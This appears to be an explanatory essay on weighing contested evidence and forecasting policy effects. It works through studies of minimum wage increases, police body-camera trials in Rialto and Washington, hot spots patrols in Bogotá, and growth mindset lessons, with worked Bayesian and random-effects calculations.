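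Overlapping minimum wage increases make it harder to test whether employment was already changing before each increase. Employment was already falling in the year before some of them. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez attribute this decline to states that had already raised their minimum wage shortly before. When they kept only increases at least five years apart, the earlier decline disappeared and the estimated job losses grew. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) reports that the economist Jonathan Roth still suspects a larger problem with earlier trends than Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's charts imply.

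The restaurant results in the 2024 analysis depend most on how states are weighted. Giving each state equal weight changed the own-wage elasticity from −0.03 to −0.38, while the population denominator made little difference. Counting larger states more gives a result closer to the experience of the average American, but an official in Nebraska might reasonably care more about the average state, which equal weights describe.

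California and New York account for most of the gap. Without them, the own-wage elasticity is −0.43 with population weights and −0.51 with equal weights. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez suggest this is because minimum wages affect fewer workers in large, expensive cities. But restaurant pay rose by 3.1% with the two states included and by 2.4% without them, which does not fit that explanation well unless the two states also raised their minimum wages by more. Removing them was also bound to make the estimate more negative, because they had pushed it up the most.

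The two sides have disagreed for longer about **which areas to compare**. In *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016) argued that apparent job losses among teenagers mostly reflected earlier trends in the states that raised their minimum wages. Dube had earlier tried to avoid such trends by comparing neighbouring counties across state borders, and found no effect on restaurant jobs. In *What's Across the Border*, Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2022) replaced the county pairs with commuting zones that cross state borders, and found job losses instead.

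The strongest evidence for Neumark's side comes from restaurants. Using the 2019 paper's increases, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found a loss of 0.93% even when they measured jobs per current resident, so the dispute over population can't explain all of the loss. The 2024 analysis defined increases differently and found almost no loss with its original weights. Only 38 of its 60 increases match the ones that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez kept after removing overlaps, which shows how much the results depend on what counts as an increase.

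Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* (June 2026) makes a simpler comparison, between 30 states that raised their minimum wages after 2013 and 20 that kept the federal minimum of $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown by 7.7% more in the states that raised their minimums, and restaurant jobs per resident by 0.3% more, plus or minus 3.3 points. A comparison of neighbouring counties gave a 4.2% rise in pay and a 0.5% fall in jobs, plus or minus 3.2 points.

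These results are less decisive than the flat lines on Dube's charts suggest. If the pay increases are treated as exact, the state comparison is consistent with own-wage elasticities from about −0.4 to +0.5, and the border comparison with elasticities from about −0.9 to +0.6. The state comparison makes a large job loss unlikely but can't distinguish a small one from none. It also uses population weights and jobs per resident, two of the choices that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez dispute. Dube notes that the data don't cover hours or show effects on particular groups of workers.

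### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 for workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 US locations. The Sling's *Was California’s 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* describes a 2025 study by Jeffrey Clemens and co-authors that found a 2.7% fall in fast-food employment relative to the rest of the country. They measured the change from September 2023, when the state passed the law, to September 2024. The article questions whether employers cut hiring before they had to pay more, though some may have prepared early.

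A later paper found a smaller loss. According to Altiorem's summary, *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, pay rose by about 7%, and employment fell by 1.4% in a simple comparison with 20 states at the federal minimum. The paper's preferred method used a comparison group, built mostly from Idaho and Utah, that matched California's earlier path. It found a fall of only 0.3%, which was not significant.

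The data source also affected the result. One set of payroll records counts everyone a business pays during a pay period, so when a worker quits and someone else takes the job, both can appear. When the higher wage reduced resignations, this double counting fell, and the records could show fewer workers even if the number of jobs stayed the same. Estimates from a second set of records ranged from −0.6% to +1.7%.

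If pay rose by 7%, the 2.7% loss gives an own-wage elasticity of about −0.39, and the 0.3% loss gives −0.04. The first implies nine times as many lost jobs, but both count as small on Dube and Zipperer's scale. The results come from one industry in one state, so they can't settle the national question, and they don't show what will happen over the next five years. But they do make a very large immediate loss unlikely, even from a 25% rise.

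### What surveys of economists show

The University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of prominent economists. In 2013, according to Noahpinion, 34% agreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs. In 2015, only 26% agreed that a $15 minimum would leave the employment rate of low-wage workers "substantially lower". Neumark and Shirley describe the 2015 answers as roughly symmetrical around "uncertain".

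Noahpinion suggests that the drop occurred because economists had become more aware of the evidence, but the change in wording could also explain it. An economist who expected a modest loss could agree with the first statement and reject the second, even though the second proposed a much higher minimum. An AI system shouldn't treat 26% as the probability of a substantial loss. If every panel member thought such a loss was 40% likely, perhaps none would agree with the statement. The surveys do show that it would be wrong to present either side as the settled view of economists.

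### Would a 10% rise cost jobs?

An AI system should first make the question specific. Suppose a US state raises its minimum wage by 10%, to a level within the range other states have already tried. The question is whether, about four years later, fewer low-paid people there will have jobs than if the state had not raised it.

The two sides defend rival methods, so the system can estimate the probability that each is closer to the truth and combine their forecasts. If Dube's side is closer, a reasonable forecast for the own-wage elasticity is a normal distribution centred on −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20. This centre lies between the medians of 0.02 for broad groups and −0.13 for all published studies. If Neumark's side is closer, the centre might be −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.35. This centre lies between the estimates of about −0.4 to −0.5 from the reworked 2024 analysis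 and the larger restaurant job losses, mostly around −0.6 to −1.4, after the increases studied in the 2019 paper.

| Weight on Neumark's side | Any job loss | Medium or large loss (below −0.4) | Large loss (below −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 11% | 3% |
| 25% | 69% | 21% | 7% |
| 50% | 78% | 38% | 14% |

A weight of 25% on Neumark's side seems reasonable. It can't be close to zero, because reasonable changes to the statistical weights and the list of minimum wage increases change the result for restaurants from no detectable effect to a loss of jobs. It should probably be below 50%, because much of the estimated loss in total employment is in jobs that pay well above the minimum, and because most recent studies of low-paid workers find small effects. Careful readers could defend 15% or 40%.

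With a weight of 25%, the chance of any job loss is about 70%. Neumark and Shirley found that 79% of preferred estimates were negative, but a lower figure makes sense given the signs of publication bias and the more recent results near zero. The chance of a large loss is about 7%, while 17% of the published estimates in Dube and Zipperer's collection show one. Sampling error makes extreme values more common among individual estimates than they are likely to be among the true effects.

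Raising the weight from 10% to 50% increases the chance of any job loss by about a quarter, but it more than triples the chance of a medium or large one. The AI system should therefore report both probabilities.

The system should also translate these figures into jobs. If the 10% rise increases a group's average pay by 1.5%, roughly as it did for restaurant workers in Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's estimates, the published median of −0.13 means about two fewer jobs per 1,000. A large effect would mean at least 12 fewer. The system could tell the user that a 10% rise would probably eliminate some jobs, most likely a few per 1,000 in an industry such as restaurants, with about a 7% chance of losing 12 or more per 1,000. It should give a higher chance of serious losses for a much larger rise, or in a state where the new minimum would be unusually close to typical local pay.

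## Police body cameras and hot spots patrols in early and later trials

Two policing policies have had clearer histories than the minimum wage, which is still disputed because new studies keep supporting both sides. In 2012, a small trial of body cameras seemed to show that they halved police use of force, but a much larger trial later found no reduction. Hot spots policing puts extra officers on the few streets with the most crime. Early studies found modest reductions in crime, and most later studies have also found reductions, though their results differ on whether the crime just moves elsewhere.

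### The Rialto trial

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reports a year-long trial with all 54 frontline officers in Rialto, a Californian city of 100,000 people. There were too few officers to split into two groups, so the researchers randomised shifts. Officers wore cameras on 489 shifts and no cameras on the other 499. On camera shifts, they recorded nearly every encounter and told people they were being filmed.

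Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without cameras. Complaints against the police fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. *The Effect of Police Body Cameras*, a January 2015 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that cameras "sharply reduce" both force and complaints.

The evidence on use of force was thin because it rested on only 25 incidents, 8 on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without. If cameras made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. Ariel and colleagues estimated that force was 2.08 times as common without cameras, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, meaning no difference. When they measured the gap in standard deviations instead, it was statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website on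 what works in criminal justice, lists the result as significant. An AI system that relied on that summary would miss that the result's significance depended on the choice of statistic.

With so few incidents, the ratio could be significant only if the measured reduction in force was about 56% or more. If cameras truly reduced force by 10%, the trial had about a 4% chance of finding a significant benefit, and its estimate of that benefit would have been far too large.

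The evidence on complaints was weaker still. Of the three complaints during the trial, two came from camera shifts and one from a shift without cameras, so the randomised comparison shows no benefit. The fall from 24 complaints to three is a before-and-after comparison, and the annual count had already gone from 36 to 51 to 24 in the three years before the trial.

Use-of-force incidents also fell across the whole department, from 67 in the previous year to 25. Even on shifts without cameras, the rate was about half what it had been. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers carried habits from camera shifts into the others, which is possible because the same officers worked both. If so, the trial understated the cameras' effect. But a change in how officers reported force would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledged this problem and called for replications before cameras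 were used more widely.

### The larger camera trials

Ariel and his co-authors went on to run trials with several police forces. In *Contagious Accountability*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) studied complaints at sites in more than one country. The title refers to the idea that the influence of cameras spreads to officers who are not wearing them. According to Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, use of force rose at some sites in the multi-site trials and fell at others.

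Yokum and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Washington, DC. They randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 police officers, left another 1,035 without them, and followed outcomes for at least seven months. Each officer was supposed to stay in one condition, whereas every officer in Rialto had switched between the two. The researchers published their analysis plan before they obtained the results, and two statistical teams analysed the data separately.

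The main analysis covered 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts. The team's fuller report, *Evaluating the Effects*, gives a rate of 807 uses of force a year per 1,000 officers without cameras. Officers with cameras used force 74 more times per 1,000, or about 9% more, with a standard error of 87. The confidence interval runs from a 12% fall to a 30% rise. Given this trial, a halving of force in Washington is extremely unlikely, but a 10% reduction is still possible. Complaints were about 20% higher among officers with cameras, with a margin of error of about 29 percentage points.

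Yokum and colleagues checked whether cameras had changed the behaviour of the whole department, as Ariel and colleagues believed they had in Rialto, and found no change in force or complaints in either group after the cameras arrived. About a third of calls involved only officers without cameras, so much of the control group's work took place with no police camera nearby.

Washington may also have had less room for improvement. Its police had spent years under a reform agreement with the Justice Department, and many residents already filmed officers on their phones. The researchers checked incidents at night, when other cameras record less, and still found no effect. In each of the seven districts, the estimated effect was small and not statistically significant, although the districts began with very different rates of force. However, officers report their own use of force, so the study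 could have missed a real reduction if cameras made them report it more fully.

In 2020, Cynthia Lum and colleagues published a systematic review of 30 studies of police body cameras for the Campbell Collaboration. A news summary, *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020), reports that they found no clear or consistent effect on force, arrests or assaults on officers. Complaints tended to fall, but this could mean that encounters improved or that people became less willing to complain. Crimbrary's *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officer and Citizen Behavior* (2020) reprints the review's conclusion that there is "substantial uncertainty" about the effect on force and that cameras might work under some conditions.

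### Does it matter when officers switch the camera on?

After the multi-site trials gave conflicting results, Ariel and his co-authors suggested that cameras reduce force when officers follow a rule to record everything, and can increase it when officers decide for themselves when to record. A plausible reason is that switching on a camera in the middle of an argument could make the argument worse.

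In a footnote to the Rialto paper, the researchers had already warned that if officers have discretion over the cameras, a trial that finds no effect will be hard to interpret, because the cameras may have failed or the officers may not have used them. But they didn't predict in the footnote that force would rise, and they added that part of the explanation after the results.

An explanation chosen this way needs a new test, because trials differ in many ways. If researchers compare sites on ten unrelated features that don't matter, such as city size or shift length, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Researchers also didn't randomise officers' discretion. Officers may find it hardest to follow recording rules on violent shifts, so violence could be causing them to break the rules.

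The Washington trial partly tests whether consistent recording reduces force. Officers with cameras had to start recording as soon as they received a call, and they mostly seem to have done so. They uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the other officers. On 98% of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. If consistent recording reduced force by 30%, the Washington estimate would be more than four standard errors from the true effect.

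That is strong evidence against a large benefit from recording everything, at least in a department like Washington's, but weaker evidence against a small one. The number of videos also doesn't show whether officers pressed record before trouble began. Yokum and colleagues leave the question to further experiments, which would need to randomly assign strict and loose recording rules. Until those are done, an AI system could mention discretion as a possible reason for the mixed results, but it shouldn't tell a police department that a strict recording policy will make cameras work.

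### Updating on one small trial and one large one

Bayesian updating shows how much each trial should have changed a reader's mind. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of force with cameras to force without them, so zero means no effect and a negative number means less force. Suppose a sceptic starts with a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. The sceptic then believes there is a two-in-three chance that cameras change force by no more than about 15% in either direction.

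If the sceptic's current estimate is *m*, with standard deviation *s*, and a new trial reports *x*, with standard error σ, then the updated estimate and its standard deviation are:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{m/s^2 + x/\sigma^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\sigma^2}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s^2 + 1/\sigma^2}}$$

The sceptic weights each result by its precision. Rialto's result is −0.73, with a standard error of 0.42, so it gets 11% of the weight and moves the sceptic's estimate from zero to −0.08. Washington's result is +0.09, with a standard error of 0.10, so it gets 65% of the weight in the next update and moves the estimate to +0.03.

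The table compares the sceptic with someone who has no prior view and believes whatever the trials show.

| Evidence so far | Sceptic's estimate | Sceptic: any reduction | Sceptic: at least 10% | Trials alone: any reduction | Trials alone: at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 50% | 24% | – | – |
| Rialto | 8% less force | 72% | 43% | 96% | 93% |
| Rialto and Washington | 3% more force | 37% | 5% | 34% | 7% |

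After the Rialto trial, the two readers disagreed widely about whether cameras cut force by at least 10%, but they almost agreed after the Washington trial. The choice of prior matters most when the only evidence is a small trial, which is also when people are most likely to ask whether a new policy works. In 2015, an AI system should have said that cameras probably reduced force (about 70% confidence), and that the true reduction was probably far smaller than the reported halving.

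The sceptic still gave Rialto too much weight, because the trial's standard error treats the 988 shifts as independent even though the same 54 officers worked all of them. A more realistic standard error would be larger.

The calculation also assumes that cameras have the same effect everywhere. If true effects vary between cities with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the same scale, these two trials imply a 49% chance that cameras would reduce force in a new city, and a 22% chance of a reduction of at least 10%. These figures are close to the sceptic's starting estimates, because even a very large trial covers only one city. The other trials in the Campbell review add evidence from other cities and found no consistent effect, so a reasonable forecast for a new city would be about 45% for any reduction and 15% for one of at least 10%.

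### Extra patrols at crime hot spots

A hot spot is a small place with a lot of crime, such as a street corner, a block or a single address. By some estimates, half of a city's crime happens in such places. Hot spots policing concentrates officers there, usually through extra patrols, searches or arrests. Some programmes also try to fix whatever attracts the crime, such as poor lighting or an abandoned building. Extra police should discourage crime by making offenders think they are more likely to be caught.

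An early randomised trial in Minneapolis found that extra patrols at crime hot spots reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13%. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) later reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot spots policing, including 27 randomised trials. Researchers reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests. The average reduction was 0.13 SD overall, 0.11 SD in the randomised trials and 0.17 SD in the other studies, so the effect was smaller in the better-designed studies but still present.

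A reduction of 0.13 SD doesn't tell a police chief how many crimes the patrols would prevent. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, therefore recalculated the effects as ratios of crime counts:

$$\text{relative incidence rate ratio} = \frac{\text{crimes after} / \text{crimes before, in patrolled places}}{\text{crimes after} / \text{crimes before, in comparison places}}$$

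Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 76 in the patrolled places and from 100 to 95 in the others. The ratio is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80, a relative fall of 20%. The same fall could be a small or large effect in standard deviation units, depending on how much crime varies between places.

### How far to trust the criminology literature

Research practices in criminology give some reason to discount the average effect. Pridemore, Makel and Plucker examined the field's journals in 2018 and found that criminologists rarely publish replications. SCORE adds little evidence because it tested only five criminology claims. Camera trials and hot spots trials are unusual because, in each case, many teams have tested roughly the same idea.

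Publication bias is probably present too. Braga and colleagues found an average effect of 0.20 SD in journal articles but only 0.06 SD in reports, theses and other work outside journals. They reasonably regard the gap as a sign that their search found less favourable studies. But an AI system that had learned mainly from journals would expect an effect more than three times as large as the average outside them. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the programmes. The trim-and-fill correction, also used on the nudge studies, lowered the overall average only from 0.13 to 0.10 SD, but it can miss a lot of bias.

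Researchers can also choose which outcomes to emphasise, such as violent crime, burglary or emergency calls. When Braga and colleagues took only the largest effect from each study, the average was 0.20 SD, compared with 0.10 when they took only the smallest. The same data could therefore make the effect look about twice as large if all researchers emphasised their best outcome rather than their worst.

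Many of the trials were also small. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, report that the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. If the true effect is 0.11 SD, a simple comparison of 30 places with 30 others has about a 6% chance of finding a significant reduction. Adjusting for earlier crime might halve the standard error, which would raise the chance to only about 13%. These figures are rough because the studies measured crime in many different ways. Still, a long list of significant reductions from trials this small is a reason to suspect that some researchers chose favourable outcomes or analyses.

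An effect between 0.06 and 0.11 SD seems more likely than the headline figure of 0.13. The evidence for some reduction is still much stronger than it is for body cameras. The average in the randomised trials was clearly above zero, and the unpublished studies also found a reduction.

### Displaced crime in Bogotá

It is harder to tell whether patrols prevent crime or move it to nearby streets. Braga and colleagues combined 40 tests of crime near the patrolled places and found that it fell there too, by an average of 0.09 SD. They concluded that the benefits of patrols are more likely to spread than to be cancelled by displacement. But small trials are poorly suited to detecting displacement, because displaced crimes may be spread thinly over many streets.

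In 2016, Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger experiment covering 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. The police gave 756 of them extra patrols for eight months, which raised patrol time there from about 92 to 169 minutes a day. Some streets also received services such as better lighting and rubbish collection. The researchers used police records for the whole city and surveyed about 24,000 people.

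Reported crime fell by about 13% on the streets with extra patrols, but the estimate was imprecise (p = 0.39). An index that also included residents' views of safety improved by 0.13 SD, which was not significant either. Taken alone, the trial is inconclusive about patrolled streets, but its estimates are in the same direction as those in earlier research and close in size. They are not fully independent of the Campbell average, because Braga and colleagues included an early version of this experiment in their review.

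Crime seemed to rise on nearby streets. The estimated increase was only 0.017 crimes per street over eight months (p = 0.11), but about 52,000 streets were close enough to be affected. By these estimates, the extra patrols prevented about 74 crimes on the patrolled streets and added about 872 nearby. With the city services included, the estimated net effect was about 800 more crimes, or 2% of the city's total, with a 95% interval from 914 fewer to 1,926 more.

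The estimated increase of 872 crimes on nearby streets can't all be displacement if the patrols prevented only 74. Either the patrols prevented many more crimes than estimated, or most of the increase was due to chance or some other cause. Displacement would cancel the 74 prevented crimes completely if it added only about 0.0014 crimes to each nearby street. That is less than a tenth of the estimated increase per street, which even this experiment could not distinguish from zero.

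Blattman and colleagues concluded that the programme did not reduce total crime by more than 2 or 3%. This finding is mainly evidence about whether the patrols' benefits spread to nearby streets. At the rate seen on comparison streets, the 756 patrolled streets would have had about 560 crimes, or roughly 1.4% of the city's total, so preventing all of them would have reduced citywide crime by less than 2%. A larger fall was possible only if nearby streets also became safer, as the earlier reviews had led the city to expect. The average spread of benefits in an earlier review of mostly US studies was at the very edge of the range consistent with the Bogotá results.

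These figures come from a January 2019 draft of a paper published in 2021 in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*. The draft also describes a large trial in Medellín that found small direct effects and no sign that benefits spread. Many of the Bogotá streets had only moderate crime, so not all were hot spots in the usual sense. On the most dangerous tenth of streets, the estimated reduction was about 25%, but it was not statistically significant.

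For a city planning similar patrols, a reasonable forecast is an 80% chance that reported crime will fall on the patrolled streets. About 78% of the effects in the Campbell review were reductions. Sampling error would have hidden some real reductions, and publication bias would have left some failures unpublished. The chance that crime will fall across the whole area, including nearby streets, is lower, perhaps 60%. An AI system should give both figures, since a resident of one dangerous block and a mayor may need different answers.

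The effect of hot spots patrols may also depend on the type of crime. In Bogotá, the estimates imply that patrols led to about 990 more property crimes across the city and 177 fewer violent ones. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a patrol can steal elsewhere, while a fight that a patrol prevents may not happen later or in another place. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and the evidence for a difference between them was modest (p = 0.07). As with officers' discretion over cameras, the idea needs a test on new data, but it gives a city worried mainly about violence slightly more reason to try the patrols.

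## Growth mindset lessons and effects that vary between schools

Extra patrols may work better on some streets than on others, but most trials of hot spots policing were too small to detect the difference. Education researchers have better evidence on such variation, because one team gave the same short lesson to pupils in 65 US high schools. The lesson teaches a growth mindset, which is the belief that people can develop their intelligence through effort, better study methods and help from others. A pupil with a fixed mindset may take a bad mark as proof of low ability and stop trying. In theory, if the lesson changes that belief, pupils will take on harder work and get better grades.

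*Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?* (Macnamara and Burgoyne, 2022) traces much of the enthusiasm for mindset lessons to a 2007 study by Lisa Blackwell, Kali Trzesniewski and Carol Dweck, the psychologist behind the theory. The study compared 48 seventh-graders who had mindset lessons with 43 who had other sessions. Grades did not rise in the mindset group but fell in the comparison group, and the researchers concluded that the lessons had prevented a decline. In a simple comparison of 91 pupils, a difference must be about 0.41 SD or more to be significant, so a study of this size can easily exaggerate an effect. By 2021, other papers had cited the study over 4,000 times, and Dweck and other mindset researchers had founded a company that sells the lessons.

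### One lesson in 65 schools

Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) ran a much stronger test in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*. They drew a random sample of 139 public high schools, of which 65 took part and supplied grades. Software randomly assigned 12,490 ninth-graders, aged 14 to 15, to a growth mindset lesson or a similar-looking lesson about how the brain works. Each lesson had two online sessions of about 25 minutes. In the mindset version, pupils read that the brain grows stronger with use, like a muscle, and explained the idea to an imagined future pupil who was struggling. Teachers didn't know which lesson each pupil had.

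The team registered its analysis plan in advance and named a target group, the 6,320 pupils whose earlier grades were in the lower half at their school. The lesson raised their grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16), or 0.11 SD. The share of these pupils with an average below 2.0 fell from 46% to 41%.

In *Using a Growth Mindset Intervention to Help Ninth-Graders*, Zhu, Garcia and colleagues (2019) analysed the data independently for the research organisation MDRC. They left out two schools with unclear grade records and found a significant gain in average grades across all pupils. Their work makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it isn't a replication because it used the same pupils and the same random assignment.

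The effect on lower-achieving pupils varied between schools with an estimated standard deviation of 0.09 grade points, almost as large as the average gain. Yeager and colleagues had registered the school's overall achievement as one of two possible explanations, and the lesson did have smaller effects on grades in high-achieving schools. They had also thought it might do little in the lowest-achieving schools, where teaching could be too weak for motivated pupils to benefit. The data didn't support this, though the estimates for those schools were imprecise.

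The other explanation was peer norms. The researchers let pupils choose between easy and hard maths problems, and measured each school's norms by how many hard ones its control group chose. The lesson raised grades more in schools where the control group chose more hard problems. Among low- and middle-achieving schools, the estimated gain was 0.18 grade points in those with the most supportive norms.

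### Trials in England and elsewhere

A large English trial, reported by Foliano, Hoskins and Rolfe in *Perseverance in the classroom*, found no such gain. It involved about 5,000 pupils aged 10 to 11 in 101 primary schools. Teachers in half the schools had a day of training, then taught eight weekly sessions of up to two and a half hours. The pupils later sat national tests, which outside examiners marked without knowing who had taken part. The effects were −0.03 SD in maths, −0.01 in reading and 0.01 in grammar and spelling, and none of the confidence intervals went above 0.10. Pupils eligible for free school meals did no better, and neither did pupils who started with a fixed mindset.

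The English lessons did raise pupils' self-reported growth mindset beliefs, by 0.42 SD, compared with about 0.33 SD among lower-achieving pupils in the US experiment. Final questionnaires were missing for almost a third of the English pupils, but the result still suggests that changing this belief isn't enough to raise test scores.

The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the trial, suggests that growth mindset ideas were already widespread in English schools. It reports that most teachers in the comparison schools knew the theory and that over a third had attended training days based on it. But if those schools had already been teaching the ideas effectively, the programme should not have produced such a large difference in beliefs. The pupils may also have been too young, or national tests may respond less to motivation than school grades do. The trial can't separate these explanations,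 because the English and US programmes differed in all of these ways at once.

Foliano and colleagues also describe trials with better results. In a 2025 study of 97 disadvantaged French middle schools, Huillery and co-authors found higher test scores after pupils attended three sessions a year for four years. A 2019 study in Istanbul, by Alan and co-authors, found large gains in primary schools. Both programmes taught more than the belief that intelligence can grow. The French one also tried to convince pupils that they controlled their own results. These trials give some reason to expect that longer programmes can work, but they provide little evidence about lessons of less than an hour.

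### Two summaries of overlapping evidence

In late 2022, *Psychological Bulletin* published online two meta-analyses of growth mindset lessons. They appeared 21 days apart, according to The Hechinger Report's *Does growth mindset matter?*

Macnamara and Burgoyne combined 63 studies with 97,672 participants and found an average effect on achievement of 0.05 SD (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was no longer significant. In the six studies they rated highest for quality, the average was 0.02 SD (−0.06 to 0.10). They concluded that the apparent benefits probably came from weak designs, flawed reporting and bias.

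*A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions* (Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues, 2022) looked at "focal groups", the pupils whom the original researchers had expected to benefit most. Where schools had delivered the lessons as intended, the average effect on these pupils' achievement was 0.14 SD (0.06 to 0.22). *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* gives the figure for other pupils as 0.04 SD.

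The national experiment shows how both summaries can be accurate. In one version of the data, the effect is 0.11 SD for lower-achieving pupils and −0.01 for the rest. With half the pupils in each group, the average is 0.05 SD, the same as Macnamara and Burgoyne's figure for the whole literature. Macnamara and Burgoyne mainly asked whether the average effect was above zero, while Burnette and colleagues asked who benefits. A reader could easily mistake "0.05, probably due to bias" and "0.14 in focal groups" for opposite answers to the same question.

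Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) defended the second approach in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*. They argued that asking only whether an intervention works hides useful variation. They also reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data with Burnette and colleagues' methods and found a significant benefit for pupils at risk of poor grades. Four of the six authors had worked on the national experiment.

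In their reply, *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature* (2023), Macnamara and Burgoyne objected that the reanalysis had changed the data for 22 of the 63 studies. One was a trial in Peru that found almost no effect in Lima but effects of 0.23 to 0.35 SD in towns outside the capital. Tipton and colleagues classed only the pupils outside Lima as high-risk. Macnamara and Burgoyne argued that all the samples were high-risk, because at most 12% of pupils in any of them had satisfactory results. However, their own analysis used results only for pupils who had received the lessons, although 40% of the schools assigned to the programme never taught them. Schools that teach a new programme may differ from those that don't, so excluding those that don't can undo the balance created by random assignment.

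Macnamara and Burgoyne object more generally to the focal groups. Burnette and colleagues had not pre-registered their review, and the original researchers may have picked some of these groups after seeing which pupils improved. The groups also had little in common, ranging from pupils from poor households to pupils with fixed mindsets, so a head teacher can't use the category to identify pupils who might benefit.

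They also criticised the studies because, in 94% of them, the two groups' lessons differed in more than the growth mindset message. For example, some mindset lessons also encouraged pupils to work harder, and that encouragement might have raised grades. This is a serious problem for the theory, but it matters less to schools, because a school that wants better grades can still use a lesson that works for a different reason.

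### From an average to one school

A meta-analysis that allows effects to vary usually relies on the random-effects model. It splits the effect measured at site *i* into three parts:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2), \qquad e_i \sim N(0,s_i^2)$$

Here μ is the average true effect across sites, *u*ᵢ is the gap between that average and the true effect at site *i*, and *e*ᵢ is sampling error. The between-site standard deviation, τ, measures heterogeneity. The estimate of μ weights each result by 1/(τ² + *s*ᵢ²).

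This weighting gives small trials more influence when effects vary, which is a problem because publication bias inflates their results most. If τ is zero, a trial with a standard error of 0.02 gets 100 times the weight of a trial with a standard error of 0.20. If τ is 0.10, it gets only about five times the weight.

The confidence interval for μ depends only on its standard error, SE. The prediction interval for the true effect at a new site also has to include the variation between sites:

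$$\hat{\mu} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}, \qquad P(\text{effect} > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat{\mu}}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}}\right)$$

Suppose the average effect is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.02, close to Macnamara and Burgoyne's result before correction, and that τ, the standard deviation of true effects between sites, is 0.10. The average is 2.5 standard errors above zero (p = 0.01), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.09. But the standard deviation for a new site is √(0.10² + 0.02²), or about 0.102, so the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25. The chance of a positive effect at the new site is Φ(0.05/0.102), or about 69%, where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value.

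That chance would be 69% even if the standard error were zero. In the table, the average stays at 0.05 and the standard error at 0.02, and only the variation between sites changes.

| Between-site standard deviation | Prediction interval | Chance of any benefit | Chance of at least 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 69% | 31% |
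| 0.20 | −0.34 to 0.44 | 60% | 40% |

When effects vary more between schools, a given school is less certain to benefit but more likely to benefit a lot. A school that can try the lesson cheaply and drop it if it fails might prefer the bottom row to the top one.

For growth mindset lessons, a realistic value of τ, the standard deviation of true effects between settings, is 0.10 SD. Burnette and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.08 to 0.35 SD for focal groups, which implies a τ of about 0.10 and roughly a 90% chance of a positive effect in a new study's focal group. In the national experiment, the between-school standard deviation was 0.09 grade points, which is also about 0.10 SD. Lower-achieving pupils gained 0.10 grade points on average, which implies that they would benefit in about 85% of new schools. That percentage is uncertain because the evidence that effects varied between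 schools was modest (p = 0.04).

The two values of τ measure variation from different sources. Every school in the national experiment used the same lesson, so the variation came from the schools and their pupils. In a meta-analysis, the lessons, ages and outcome measures also differ.

The model also makes the English result less surprising. Suppose the true effect in a new trial comes from the example's distribution, with an average of 0.05 and a τ of 0.10. A trial with the same standard error as the English maths result, 0.048, would find a significant benefit only about 35% of the time, so a reader who believed the average of 0.05 should have expected a non-significant result.

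### Small effects in other large trials

Programmes in other fields also give different results in different places. In the 635 development papers that Vivalt collected, one study predicted the direction of a similar study's effect 61% of the time. If growth mindset lessons have a 69% chance of a positive effect at each site, the effects at two sites would have the same direction about 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). The comparison is rough, because sampling error also causes some of the differences between the studies Vivalt collected. But it suggests that results from growth mindset lessons are about as hard to generalise as those from a typical development programme.

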